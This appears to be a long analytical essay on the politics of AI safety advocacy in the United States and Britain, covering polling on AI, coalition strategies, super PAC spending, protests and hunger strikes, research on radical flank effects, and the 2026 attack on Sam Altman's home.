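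In a hypothetical district with 300,000 voters, the incumbent usually wins by 9,000 votes. If 64 per cent of voters think AI is developing too fast, but only 2 per cent of that group would choose a candidate because of it, the issue decides how 3,840 people vote. If half of them already support the challenger, who wants stricter rules, the other 1,920 switch sides. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin shrinks by 3,840 and the incumbent still wins. If 5 per cent of the group would vote on the issue, the margin shrinks by 9,600 and the incumbent loses. Raising agreement from 64 to 80 per cent would shrink the margin by only 4,800 if still only 2 per cent of those who agreed voted on the issue.

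Politicians may also act before an issue decides any election. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in 1990 that legislators worry about voters who are not yet paying attention, because a challenger could later anger them by pointing to an unpopular vote. Wiblin similarly thinks politicians are particularly scared of being blamed for an AI disaster if people had warned them and they had done nothing.

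### Where AI stands

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

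In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) summarises the AP-NORC poll as showing that eight in ten want the government to "prioritize" workers and human control. But people can give high ratings without choosing between goals, so someone who calls both of these very important, along with the economy and the environment, has not said which she would give up for the others.

Voters give AI much less priority when pollsters ask them to compare it with other issues. Shortly before the November midterm elections, the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI among voters' concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The economy, healthcare and the Iran war topped Gallup's list, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). These rankings may understate AI's importance a little,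 because a voter who blames a data centre for her electricity bill could well answer "the cost of living".

Senior congressional staff expected much the same in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Asked in April which three issues would matter most to voters in November, 93 per cent named inflation and living costs, 37 per cent named health care, and 6 per cent named AI or data centres. Their expectations for AI have probably risen since then, because company heads publicly called for a slowdown in September and data centres became prominent in major races that autumn.

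Voters who care about AI also have trouble knowing whom to reward. In a July Pew Research Center survey, 51 per cent of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. To turn this disapproval into votes, a party would first have to offer something recognisably different.

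The organised groups are far smaller than the majority they hope to speak for. Supporters of Yudkowsky and Soares are planning a march on Washington that shares the title of their book. In 2026, one supporter counted just over 1,000 people who had committed to it.

### The case for a public movement

In 2023, while raising money for her own salary as a campaigner, Holly Elmore argued that the AI safety movement was using only half the methods available to it. She wrote that ChatGPT had made AI risk a respectable subject, so campaigners could now ask the public for help. She cited polls in which between 51 and 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause.

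Elmore mainly argued that outside pressure would make insiders more effective. At the time, researchers who wanted to test a company's models had to worry about losing access to them. Elmore thought that if the public were angry enough, companies might beg for such tests to relieve pressure from the government. She also thought legislators would find it easier to resist the industry's lobbyists if they could point to pressure from voters.

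Elmore also thought campaigners could begin without a finished policy. They would communicate the "spirit of the law" and leave experts and legislators to work out the details. She thought a pause was a good message because it was short, hard to misinterpret, and put the burden on companies to prove that their systems were safe. She did not mind if regulation slowed the industry. American federal bodies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment, and she thought a few extra years would be a godsend if dangerous AI might be five years away.

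She was right that public unease would last, but three years later there is no pause. On LessWrong, robo (2024) suggested in *robo's Shortform* that 40 per cent of people might at some point realise that AI really could take over, and that nobody in the movement had a plan for using their support. Almost every post on the forum analysed AI itself rather than what governments should do with the public behind them. The 64 per cent in the AP-NORC poll are not all afraid of a takeover, so the moment robo described may not have arrived. By late 2026 the movement had more proposals, but they ranged from publishing safety plans to a worldwide ban.

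Grace argued in November 2026 that getting the public involved is "not very dangerous". Her confidence probably comes partly from her view of regulation. She thinks the only harm from a badly designed rule will very often be that it slows AI down more than intended, which she considers a minor harm. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She doubts a halt would be permanent, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

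Her argument is strong if the public's mistakes mostly cause delay, but those mistakes could do other damage. A law on a popular but minor problem could use up Congress's interest in AI, and a rule that binds only careful companies could help careless ones. The comparison with a burning person also assumes that the danger is very large. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent, and expects AI to cure serious diseases soon, has more reason to worry about a long delay.

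### Building on jobs, children and data centres

Elmore wanted a broad coalition with a pause as its central demand. Two organisers Transformer interviewed in 2026 would instead start from the problems people already have. Alex McCoy leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First. John Sherman, who spent decades in television and video production, took up AI safety after reading Yudkowsky's TIME article and is now president of the AI Risk Network.

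McCoy argues that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allies with larger constituencies. He expects Congress to deal with AI one way or another, and thinks the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. He wants to start with the people AI affects most, because he expects them to fight hardest. He thinks that, unlike talk of extinction, concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres can bring hundreds of people to a protest. He calls these concerns "symptoms" of what he sees as the underlying problem, a group of investors and executives who are gathering enormous power without answering to anyone.

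Sherman worries most about extinction, but he thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants ordinary people to raise the subject in their own communities, and he hopes to make unsafe AI bad for business. Companies depend on customers, workers and investors as well as politicians, so a coalition could pressure companies even while Congress does nothing.

Campaigns can draw on widespread public discontent with AI. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters' views of AI were even more negative, on balance, than their views of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. EconoTimes reported another poll in which 72 per cent of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community.

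Solving these problems may not prevent a catastrophe. If a county refuses a data centre, the company may build it in the next county. A law on children's chatbots may do nothing about models that companies use only internally. Protecting jobs could slow AI adoption and so reduce the money available for developing AI, but that effect is indirect. A coalition could help more by winning rules that serve several of its members, such as making AI companies liable for harm or giving inspectors access to the companies' systems.

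Even a coalition that usually drops the movement's main demand could be worth joining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the movement alone has a 2 per cent chance of getting independent audits of the most capable models into law. A coalition has a 40 per cent chance of passing some AI law, and one in ten of those laws would require the audits. The chance of getting audits is then 4 per cent, twice the movement's chance alone. If fewer than one in twenty would require them, the movement does better alone. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a weak law makes Congress think it has dealt with AI.

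A march in London in February 2026 was an early example of such a coalition. PauseAI organised it with Pull The Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies on AI. Attendance peaked at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Some attendees were illustrators who accused AI companies of copying their work, and many worried about data centres and water. One speaker, who had won a legal case against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI.

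Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, told the crowd at the protest that they had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down". That shared message was enough for a protest, but a politician would want to know what to vote for, and the protesters' proposals differed. PauseAI wants a pause, Pull The Plug wants legally binding assemblies, and one musician wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. The protesters whom Transformer asked about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had not been following it. The organisers had clearly reached people outside the usual circle, but those people would need more help to judge whether a complicated bill was any good.

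### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht warned that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He thinks public support for AI regulation is real and has already been useful, but he objects to safety donors and organisations trying to build a movement on top of it.

He argues that a movement needs a stable demand, but good AI policy keeps changing. The right rules depend on how competitive Chinese models are and which stage of training adds most to models' capabilities. If campaigners had united behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, their demand would now be unworkable. Small groups of experts can change their minds quickly, but activists often see a new demand as a betrayal. Brexit campaigners did very well by uniting people with different grievances behind one policy,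 but nobody could easily rally the same people around another issue.

Elmore's distinction between the spirit and the letter of the law is a good reply, because the principle that companies must prove their systems safe does not go out of date when training methods change, and legislators can let an agency set the thresholds. But Leicht also warns that the vaguer a demand is, the more easily a politician can satisfy it with something ineffective. Trump's behaviour somewhat supports that warning. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that by March 2026, with the midterms approaching, he was embracing some regulation on "the sorest points of public concern".

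Another objection is that nobody can see whether the movement is succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the figures to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits. AI safety campaigners cannot measure the risk of extinction this way, and some apparent victories may be harmful. For example, a company that stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally may look as if it has become more careful. Campaigners can at least count audits, laws and reported incidents, although reports may increase because companies have started looking for problems. The movement would therefore depend on experts to judge its progress. This matters less in a campaign for one bill, where everyone can see whether the bill passed.

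Leicht expects other causes to take over the movement. Hostility to big companies, environmental worries and fear of inequality motivate more people than concern about loss of control does, and he expects politicians to exploit these feelings in 2028. McCoy's side can reply that the movement has little to lose, since extinction already comes last among the public's concerns about AI. The movement does have little public attention to lose, but some of its proposals already get a hearing in legislatures, and an ally could bargain them away. Partners could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which demands none of them may trade.

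The objection about astroturfing is the most original. Leicht points out that politicians who hear from a few thousand angry people don't care much about those votes, but treat the anger as a sign of what many other voters feel. Once they learn that donors paid organisers to produce the anger, it becomes a weaker sign, even if most of the callers were sincere.

A hypothetical example shows how much less reliable a flood of calls could become as a sign that voters care about a bill. Suppose they care in 20 per cent of districts. Without organisers, legislators get a flood of calls in 50 per cent of those districts and 5 per cent of the others, so a legislator who gets one can be about 71 per cent sure that her voters care. If paid organisers raise those rates to 60 and 40 per cent, she can be only about 27 per cent sure.

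The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions before safety groups turned to paying video creators. Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants faster AI development, dismisses such work as "propaganda" and blames "unaccountable dark money". Organisers can answer part of this criticism by naming their funders, since the deception lies in presenting a funded campaign as spontaneous. Politicians can also use polls to gauge public opinion, and the results do not depend on who calls their offices.

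Staying silent can also leave politicians with a false impression of public opinion. Wiblin says someone, he doesn't know who, is running networks of automated accounts on X to make people think most of the public opposes regulation. If he is right, officials who judge opinion by social media are already being misled, and only large numbers of real people can correct that by speaking up.

Finally, Leicht fears that a movement's worst moments would discredit the experts. Few people know much about AI safety, so their whole impression of it could come from a protest on the news, and policy groups that share donors with the protesters would find it hard to distance themselves. For example, the Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction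 to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

Elmore had heard this fear many times by 2023. She replied that one group's behaviour would do less damage to the rest as more people formed their own opinions about AI. The attacks of September 2026 also suggest that keeping experts away from activists would not have protected the experts, because the Trump administration mostly targeted donors, charities and effective altruism.

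### Narrow groups instead

Leicht would rather have many groups that each speak for a particular constituency. His model is Encode, which made progress by using its identity as a youth organisation to push for laws against child sexual abuse material. Unions could campaign on AI at work, and artists on copyright. He thinks such groups would be harder to capture, because their members joined for a specific reason, and that their mistakes would do less harm to safety researchers. They could still support useful bills.

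In practice, Leicht's proposal is fairly close to McCoy's. Both would rely on workers, artists and parents, but Leicht would keep them in separate organisations without a common AI safety identity. This has two weaknesses. If safety donors pay for the narrow groups, journalists will find the connection and the charge of astroturfing will return, perhaps in a worse form. And a group of illustrators has no particular reason to campaign for tests of a model's ability to escape human control. Encode has supported laws on the most capable models, including SB 1047 and SB 53, but in doing so it acted less like a narrow group.

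### Who defeated the moratorium?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to it, and 17 Republican governors later did too. Child-safety groups feared losing state protections, and musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against the clause on the populist right.

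In the last days of June, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version of the clause with exceptions for child safety and performers. Critics on the right and child-safety groups attacked the exceptions as too weak, and she abandoned the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Cruz himself voted to remove it, so the margin mostly reflects how senators vote once a proposal has already lost. The outcome had depended on a handful of Republicans.

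Leicht attributes the moratorium's defeat to genuine popular opposition, which Bannon and Blackburn channelled, and says that PauseAI contributed very little by comparison. He thinks the moratorium's supporters would have dismissed this opposition if safety groups had spent the previous months organising populists. That claim cannot be tested. However, two AI safety groups, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, openly campaigned against the moratorium, and senators still took the opposition seriously. Visible involvement by safety groups evidently does not always undermine a campaign, at least when others lead it.

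McCoy's side can also cite the result as evidence, because people with very different grievances defeated a measure that large technology companies wanted. But the coalition had an unusual advantage because the moratorium would have taken powers away from state officials, who had strong reasons to resist and easy access to their senators. The coalition's members also needed to agree only on removing the moratorium, and agreeing on a federal law to replace it would have been much harder.

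The victory was also incomplete. That December, public pressure stopped Congress a second time, and a similar clause was left out of the annual defence bill. Within days, however, Trump acted without Congress and signed his order against state AI laws.

### Super PACs and the 2026 elections

Campaign money gives politicians another reason to expect punishment. By the spring of 2026 Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes most AI regulation, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. The safety side had less money. Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action in February helped narrow the gap, but it also made it easier to describe the safety campaign as one company's attempt to hurt its rivals.

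Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent about $10 million in early 2024 against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. Its advertisements hardly mentioned cryptocurrency. Porter might well have lost anyway, but other politicians saw that angering the industry could hurt their own campaigns. This threat can influence politicians even if the advertisements change very few votes.

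Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Early advertising attacked his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for ICE, instead of his views on AI. The result of such a race depends at least as much on voters' feelings about immigration as on their views on AI regulation.

Counting winners is also a poor way to judge a super PAC. One that backs 45 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning, and 5 who each have an even chance, can expect about 45 wins out of 50, a 90 per cent success rate, without changing any votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters cannot simply follow their party.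 Spending on AI is therefore more likely to matter in primaries than it was in November's general elections.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 election, in which Trump was a more obvious issue than the technology industry. In July, 42 per cent of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump and 22 per cent as a vote for him, according to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026). Among Democrats and people leaning towards them, 81 per cent saw it as a vote against him. Some commentators also saw the result as a judgement on the technology industry. Willison (2026) quotes the journalist Nilay Patel, from a podcast titled *Big Tech lost big in the 2026 election*, connecting anger at AI with its costs and with company heads who court Trump, which is much like McCoy's account of the "disease".

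Legislators' behaviour in 2027 will be more informative than the number of seats won. If fear of Leading the Future deters legislators, members from districts where it spent heavily should become less willing to sponsor AI bills than similar members elsewhere. If the safety committees have offset that fear, the difference should be small. Researchers would need to compare each member with their own record before 2026, because super PACs choose where to spend partly based on how politicians already vote.

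### Does attention divide the parties?

Elmore thought AI would become political whatever campaigners did, and hoped a diverse coalition would make it harder for either party to claim the cause. Her nightmare in 2023 was that Trump would say he wanted to "Pause AI", and that his opponents would then identify with the people who wanted to speed it up. Trump instead spent the autumn of 2026 arguing against a slowdown, because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

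Voters have not divided much by party over AI so far. Ortutay and Sanders report that people in both parties are concerned about the speed of AI, and that most Democrats and Republicans agree on protecting workers. In Punchbowl's survey, 7 per cent of Democratic staff and 5 per cent of Republican staff expected AI to be among voters' top three issues. If Democrats start to rate AI as more important than Republicans do, that alone will not prove polarisation, since Saad found that in October Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did.

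The gap between the parties did not widen as AI got more attention. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 45 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025, when AI was constantly in the news, about half of each party said so. Republicans were more likely to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively (just over half did, compared with just over a third of Democrats), probably in part because a Republican was president.

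Public attention to an issue seems to divide voters mainly when party leaders send opposing signals about it. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people who follow politics closely adopt the positions of leaders they already support. On AI, those signals are still mixed. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes many competing factions instead of two sides, and Republicans can hear Bannon warn about the same companies that David Sacks defends. The signals could quickly split along party lines in 2027 if a Democratic Congress passes an AI law and Trump vetoes it.

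Campaigners can influence the signals politicians receive a little through the partners they choose. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which began in 2026 and wants a treaty between the United States and China, has recruited two unions with about 1,000 members each, an effective altruism group and the University of Pittsburgh's Democrats. The unions give it far more members than most local AI groups have. But Pennsylvania has one senator from each party, and the Republican senator's staff could easily see that list of partners as a reason not to return the coalition's calls.

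## What protest and radical action do to the rest of the movement

A coalition can choose its partners but has no control over who else protests against AI. When activists block a company's doors or somebody attacks an executive's home, the news reaches millions of people who have never heard of any AI safety group. Some of them will think worse of everyone who worries about AI, while others may find people who politely ask for audits sensible by comparison.

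### From marches to arrests

Most AI protests have been legal and small. Pull The Plug counted 500 people across the whole day of the London march in February 2026. Stop the AI Race, a rally in San Francisco the next month, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. Transformer doubted that a demand as hedged as "pause if everyone else does" could attract many more. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, a PauseAI volunteer helped organise an emergency protest calling on the government to act, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*.

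Hunger strikes need far fewer people. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Michaël Trazzi, who had found a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing its most advanced models if the other major companies agreed to stop too. He told Dazed that he had looked for a request Hassabis might agree to within weeks. The strikes got a fair amount of press coverage, but UnHerd (2026) reports that neither company responded.

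Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company's shares started trading. A second person joined him the next day. Callender listed eight conditions and said he would end the strike if any one of them were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). He wants Anthropic to end recursive self-improvement, display a message titled "AI might kill everyone" on its products, stop training AI, and put at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, among other demands. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, adds that Callender would also stop if he found "a better marginal use" of his time. He was still fasting on 2 December and had threatened to continue for more than 40 days.

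Other protesters have broken the law. More than 100 people demonstrated at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day of the company's IPO, and police arrested at least four of them for blocking the front doors, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). Those arrested included Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI. He had earlier chained the doors of OpenAI, according to Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind*.

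### What the groups allow

PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. Stop AI is willing to break the law by blocking doors, but condemns violence. Pull The Plug calls itself non-violent. Yudkowsky wants governments to uphold a treaty by force if they have to, but rejects violence by individuals.

A group cannot always make its members follow its rules. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat purportedly from an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Transformer reported that both Stop AI and PauseAI issued statements against violence. Even if the threat was empty, it was bad for the movement's relations with OpenAI's staff, some of whom share the movement's concerns and could have been useful allies.

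The Center for AI Safety has been strict about language as well as actions. When it parted with John Sherman over his podcast remark about burning down the labs, it said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman explained that he had meant the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once people learned that companies were risking their lives, which is a much milder claim than the one he made on the podcast. The Center lost an experienced communicator, but the remark would have been very hard to explain if somebody had later attacked a lab. Sherman still campaigns through his own organisations, so the decision protected the Center more than the movement.

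Many people in the movement dislike even hunger strikes. One effective altruist reported a forum post about the 2025 strike to the moderators, fearing that the attention would encourage others to harm themselves. Another replied that effective altruists are far too quick to dismiss such protests as useless. A third wanted the community to presume that anyone who decides to risk their life has miscalculated, especially if others who share their values disagree.

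In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) sees a gap between the urgency of the movement's warnings and its openness to drastic measures. Someone who thinks everyone's life is at stake has a strong reason to avoid any tactic that might make politicians stop listening, so this gap need not be hypocrisy.

### How radicals can help or harm moderates

Radicals can raise or lower public support for a movement's moderates, which researchers call the "radical flank effect". They may help by drawing attention to the issue or by making the moderates look reasonable in comparison. They may do harm if the public blames the moderates for what the radicals did. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that both happen, and that violence in particular can make a whole movement feel "tarnished".

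The best-known experiments found that one group's radical tactics slightly increased support for a moderate group in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, had 1,116 Americans read about two animal rights groups, one after the other. Some participants read that the first group held marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic and threw the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals over streets and delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate second group. Participants who had read about the radical tactics rated their support for the moderate group at 5.25 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 for the rest.

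A second experiment, with 1,656 people, tested the same idea on climate groups. In the radical version, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 after this version and 69.3 after the peaceful one. People also said they were more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions after the radical version (53.1 compared with 48.9).

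Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. The average person who had read about them therefore supported the moderates more than about 56 per cent of the other participants did. In the first experiment, they also lowered support for the radicals themselves by almost one point, four times what the moderates gained. Republicans and Democrats reacted in much the same way, and the radical tactics did not measurably reduce support for animal welfare or climate policies.

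Simpson and colleagues also varied the first group's demands. In the climate experiment, the group called for either an end to all fossil fuels within a year or a gradual phase-out in cars and buildings over 15 years. The more extreme demand did not help the moderate group. These experiments suggest that the public pays more attention to activists' tactics than to their demands, so MIRI's call for a worldwide shutdown may not make safety audits look modest to the public. A legislator choosing between two bills might react differently.

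Participants read about the two groups minutes apart, which made the groups easy to contrast. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this design favours a positive result. Outside an experiment, people may hear about a blockade in March and a policy proposal in June, and remember only that both came from people worried about AI.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on the effect of violent radicals, one with 485 people in Britain and one with 455 in the United States. The moderates gained support in the British experiment, but in the American one the main effect was that the radicals lost support.

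A much larger experiment in France, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit for moderates. It had 8,001 participants and tested protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme protests lowered support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the drop was bigger for more extreme protests. With so many participants, the experiment would probably have detected a benefit as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found. French and American attitudes to protest may differ, but nobody has shown that this explains the conflicting results.

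Researchers also disagree about whether extreme protest damages the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier paper by Feinberg, Willer and a colleague, found that extreme protests reduced support for the cause in experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests, compared with moderate ones, made people like the activists less but worry more about climate change.

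### A real blockade

The main evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Britain. From 7 to 11 November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, which campaigns against fossil fuels, climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after that week. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

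Just Stop Oil's protest probably caused only part of that rise. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by about 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness. But average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, which would explain about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support, or about a third. A United Nations climate conference overlapped with the protest and may explain much of the rest.

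The conference could also explain the link. People who followed the news closely that week would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the conference, and the conference might have warmed them to Friends of the Earth. Ostarek and colleagues found no sign that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil raised support for climate policies. It went with slightly lower support, especially among people who already disliked environmental groups, although that could be chance. Gaining sympathy while losing support for policies would be a bad result for AI safety groups, because they need votes for laws more than they need to be liked.

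### Can the public tell AI groups apart?

Friends of the Earth had campaigned in Britain for about 50 years by then, so few people would have confused it with the activists on the gantries. Simpson and colleagues think this separation matters a great deal, and they expect moderates to gain more if they publicly distance themselves from radicals. If opponents persuade the public that the two are one group, the benefit could shrink or even become a loss.

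AI safety groups are badly placed to distance themselves from radical protest. Trazzi, the hunger striker, organised Stop the AI Race, where Soares of MIRI and Elmore of PauseAI US spoke. He has also been a Frame Fellow, one of the video creators that the movement supports. Many of the movement's organisations depend on the same few donors. The leaders of several well-known groups signed a statement against Anthropic the day before protesters blocked its doors, and a casual reader could easily take the two events for one campaign. Critics such as David Sacks already attack the whole network as a single entity.

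Separate funding would help a little, but voters rarely look up who pays for a campaign. A group's public identity probably matters more. A teachers' union that wants limits on AI in schools has its own members and history, and few people would confuse it with Stop AI. This supports both the narrow groups Leicht prefers and the broader partners McCoy wants to recruit. A blockade should also hurt ControlAI less with the MPs it has briefed than with strangers, because officials who meet a policy group regularly can judge it for themselves.

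The experiments tested tactics that disrupted other people's lives or damaged property, so they provide little evidence about hunger strikes, which endanger only the strikers. The public may find a hunger strike admirable, disturbing or odd, and nobody has measured which reaction is most common when the strike is about AI.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was injured. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he told guards there that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. Local News Matters reports that officers found kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning". According to federal authorities, the document called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed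 names and addresses.

Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder. He also faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

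His known connection with organised activism is slight. He joined PauseAI's forum on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack and posted about 34 messages. According to Fortune (2026), PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, although one was "ambiguous". PauseAI had an interest in playing down the connection, but reporters could check its account because the forum was public. He had also published essays online about existential risk.

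PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack, but many people outside the movement did not. Transformer collected jokes and praise from Reddit and Instagram, where some users posted under what appeared to be their real names and one asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail. These comments show that some people were delighted, but they can't be used to estimate how common that reaction was.

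No published poll seems to have measured whether the attack changed trust in AI safety groups. The attack did not obviously damage support for regulation. The bipartisan House draft came out two months later, and in September most Americans still thought that AI was developing too fast. But a modest loss of trust in the groups could easily have gone unnoticed, because people can support regulation without trusting those who campaign for it.

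### Do extinction warnings encourage violence?

In its coverage of the attack, Transformer points out that someone who believes a few companies are about to kill everyone could conclude that burning down an office is the lesser evil. It compares this to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. The movement may be more susceptible to this reasoning than most, because many of its members learned to judge actions by their expected consequences. Trazzi told Dazed that protests might become more drastic as people grow more desperate.

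Moreno-Gama's essays and the document are the main evidence that warnings played a part. If he was psychotic, the warnings may have shaped his delusions without causing the violence. Within two days of the attack, police arrested two other people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and police released them while the investigation continued. Many people hate powerful executives for reasons unrelated to extinction. After a gunman killed the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024, many young people treated the suspect as a folk hero.

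Almost everyone who hears the warnings remains peaceful. If the 2023 poll on extinction risk was representative, about 150 million American adults thought reducing that risk should be a global priority. But a warning can leave nearly all of them peaceful and still slightly raise the chance that one unstable person commits violence, and there have been too few attacks to estimate that chance.

Transformer points out that decades of alarming messages about climate change have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might have expected. This is reassuring, but AI executives are more obvious targets. Climate change is gradual and thousands of companies contribute to it, whereas Yudkowsky warns of sudden death for everyone, and the public can name the handful of people who run the AI companies.

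Transformer also argues that political organising gives frightened people something better to do than violence. Moreno-Gama's case counts only weakly against this argument. He had found a peaceful group two years earlier, but he wrote there so rarely that he was barely involved, and a chat forum is a poor substitute for a local group whose members know one another and notice when somebody is in trouble. Researchers cannot count the attacks that organising has prevented, so for now the argument rests mostly on the climate comparison and common sense.

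Advocates who think extinction is likely can make violence less tempting without hiding their views. They can explain that killing an executive would not stop his company or its rivals, and would probably turn the public against regulation. They can also avoid calling particular people murderers. An organisation that tells newcomers they may have only a few years to live should give them something legal to do about it and somebody to talk to.

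## What other movements can and cannot show

There are no earlier AI safety movements to show what a briefing, a march or a blockade can achieve, so people look to other causes. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. Social Change Lab prefers the climate movement, and people who want a blockbuster about AI bring up a 1983 film about nuclear war. Even if they are right about those examples, the lessons may not apply to AI.

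### Choosing a comparison

Statisticians call this difficulty the reference-class problem. You can estimate how likely something is by counting how often it happened in similar cases, but the answer depends on which cases you count as similar. For example, an estimate of life expectancy for a 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons depends on whether you compare them with other smokers or other runners.

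In his book *The Coming Wave*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman groups AI with electricity, the printing press and other technologies that spread through whole economies. No society held those back for good, and he concludes that slowing AI down is not an option. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a forum essay by a researcher who had joined several AI protests, groups technologies by who is driving them and why people want to restrain them. A few very large companies are building advanced AI amid rivalry between the United States and China, and its opponents fear a catastrophe. In these respects, AI looks more like nuclear weapons, fossil fuels or genetically modified crops. Governments have restricted all three to some extent.

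Readers of the essay proposed other features. One thought AI was more like the railways, because of the profits and its importance to national competitiveness. Another pointed out that people restricted most of these technologies only after using them, whereas it might be too late to restrict a superhuman AI after its first use. By that standard, the best match is a Harvard experiment in cooling the planet with reflective particles. The researchers planned a flight in Sweden in 2021 to test their equipment, but shelved it about a month after environmental groups and the Saami Council objected. The comparison is limited, though, because a university is much easier to embarrass than a company with billions of dollars at stake.

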